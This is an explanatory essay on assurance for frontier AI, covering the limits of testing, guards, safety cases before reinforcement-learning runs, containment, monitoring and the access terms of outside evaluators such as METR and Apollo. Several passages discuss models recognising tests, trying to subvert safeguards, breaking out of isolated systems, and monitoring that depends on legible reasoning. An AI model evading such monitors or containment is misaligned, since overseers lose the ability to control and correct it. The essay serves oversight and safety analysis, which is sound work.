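Critical systems may need confidence orders of magnitude higher than ordinary products do, and Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that developers can achieve this with more of the same testing. If a model completes 1,000 independent test tasks without a serious failure, its serious failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a model that performs a million tasks a day would have about 3,000 serious failures a day. This calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones.

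OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI saw them when it let some staff use a model trained for long tasks, and it paused access. It built new evaluations from the failures before restoring limited access. More tests of the old kind might also have missed these failures.

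In a companion paper, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby recommend relying less on the AI component and surrounding it with simpler systems, called guards, that engineers understand well enough to trust. This works best if the guard does not need AI itself, which is difficult to achieve in a self-driving car. A guard that prevents collisions has to recognise other vehicles, and it may use the same kind of AI as the system it guards. If fog impairs both, the guard adds little protection.

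The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a similar gap between machine learning and safety engineering. Machine learning researchers usually aim for good average performance on test data, whereas safety engineers must limit rare and severe failures, including those in conditions the data did not cover.

This standard might rule out any powerful model, because nobody understands a large language model as well as engineers understand a flight computer. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that conventional guards are not always possible. The difficulty of meeting the standard is a reason to restrict what a model can do until better evidence is available, since that difficulty does not make weaker evidence stronger.

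### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

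The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the safeguards under alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would check their training data, isolate the model and keep tamper-proof records of its actions. They would also track how often the model recognises tests and set thresholds for blocking. Doubtful evidence would then count as a fail, as in OpenAI's decision on Astra. The thresholds can work only for recognition that the developer can detect.

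IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review the safety case and that each could veto the run. This is a pass-if-all gate. If three reviewers each independently overlooked 30 per cent of serious flaws, all three would miss only 2.7 per cent of them. But if the tests had missed a flaw and the safety case did not mention it, all three reviewers would probably miss it too.

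In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the proposal as far better than current practice but wants people outside senior management, including the board and technical staff, to hold vetoes. This would make the reviewers more independent, though they would still need evidence from different sources. thezvi also wants developers to treat attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it, and doubts that the listed measures, even combined, would be enough for a sufficiently advanced model.

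According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, David Robinson thinks, more broadly, that new rules are not enough while the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and then left the company. He wants AI companies to have redundant protections like those of nuclear plants and busy airports.

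OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) partly addresses this. The September guidelines covered only training, but the later document describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. OpenAI says that it has introduced safety cases and that the new requirements slow its releases. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and has other models try to break out of the isolated system. It also monitors most uses of the models, because the breach of Hugging Face showed that isolation alone was not enough.

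These layers are more independent than a set of similar tests, since a barrier between computers does not depend on a model's honesty. Monitoring is more vulnerable to a shared cause of failure, because it works best when the model's written reasoning shows what it intends to do.

### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can find mistakes that a company's own staff share, but only with enough access and the freedom to report them. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, and it considers some review reasonable because it lets companies share technical details safely. But METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

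OpenAI has since given outsiders more access. On 16 November 2026, it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. At Anthropic, METR staff have "employee-like" access, with exceptions such as the design of the models.

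Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, which will examine four claims:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards.
- Strong tests do not lead models to do so.
- Models have not tried it during internal use.
- Researchers could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The third claim depends partly on the fourth, because a clean record of internal use is weak evidence if researchers could not have detected an attempt. Evaluation awareness could undermine the second claim. Goodfire will examine models' internal workings, which could provide evidence that depends less on how the models behave in tests.

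OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Under these terms, readers get some warning that evidence is missing but cannot judge that evidence for themselves.

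Shared standards would need similar access. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to exceed an agreed capability limit. OpenAI would base this limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. If every company used this measure, a model at any of them could become more dangerous through better reasoning yet stay below the limit. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

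Even an evaluator with full access may be unable to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block the release. The developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so an evaluation that CAISI lacked the staff to finish would have the same effect as a pass.
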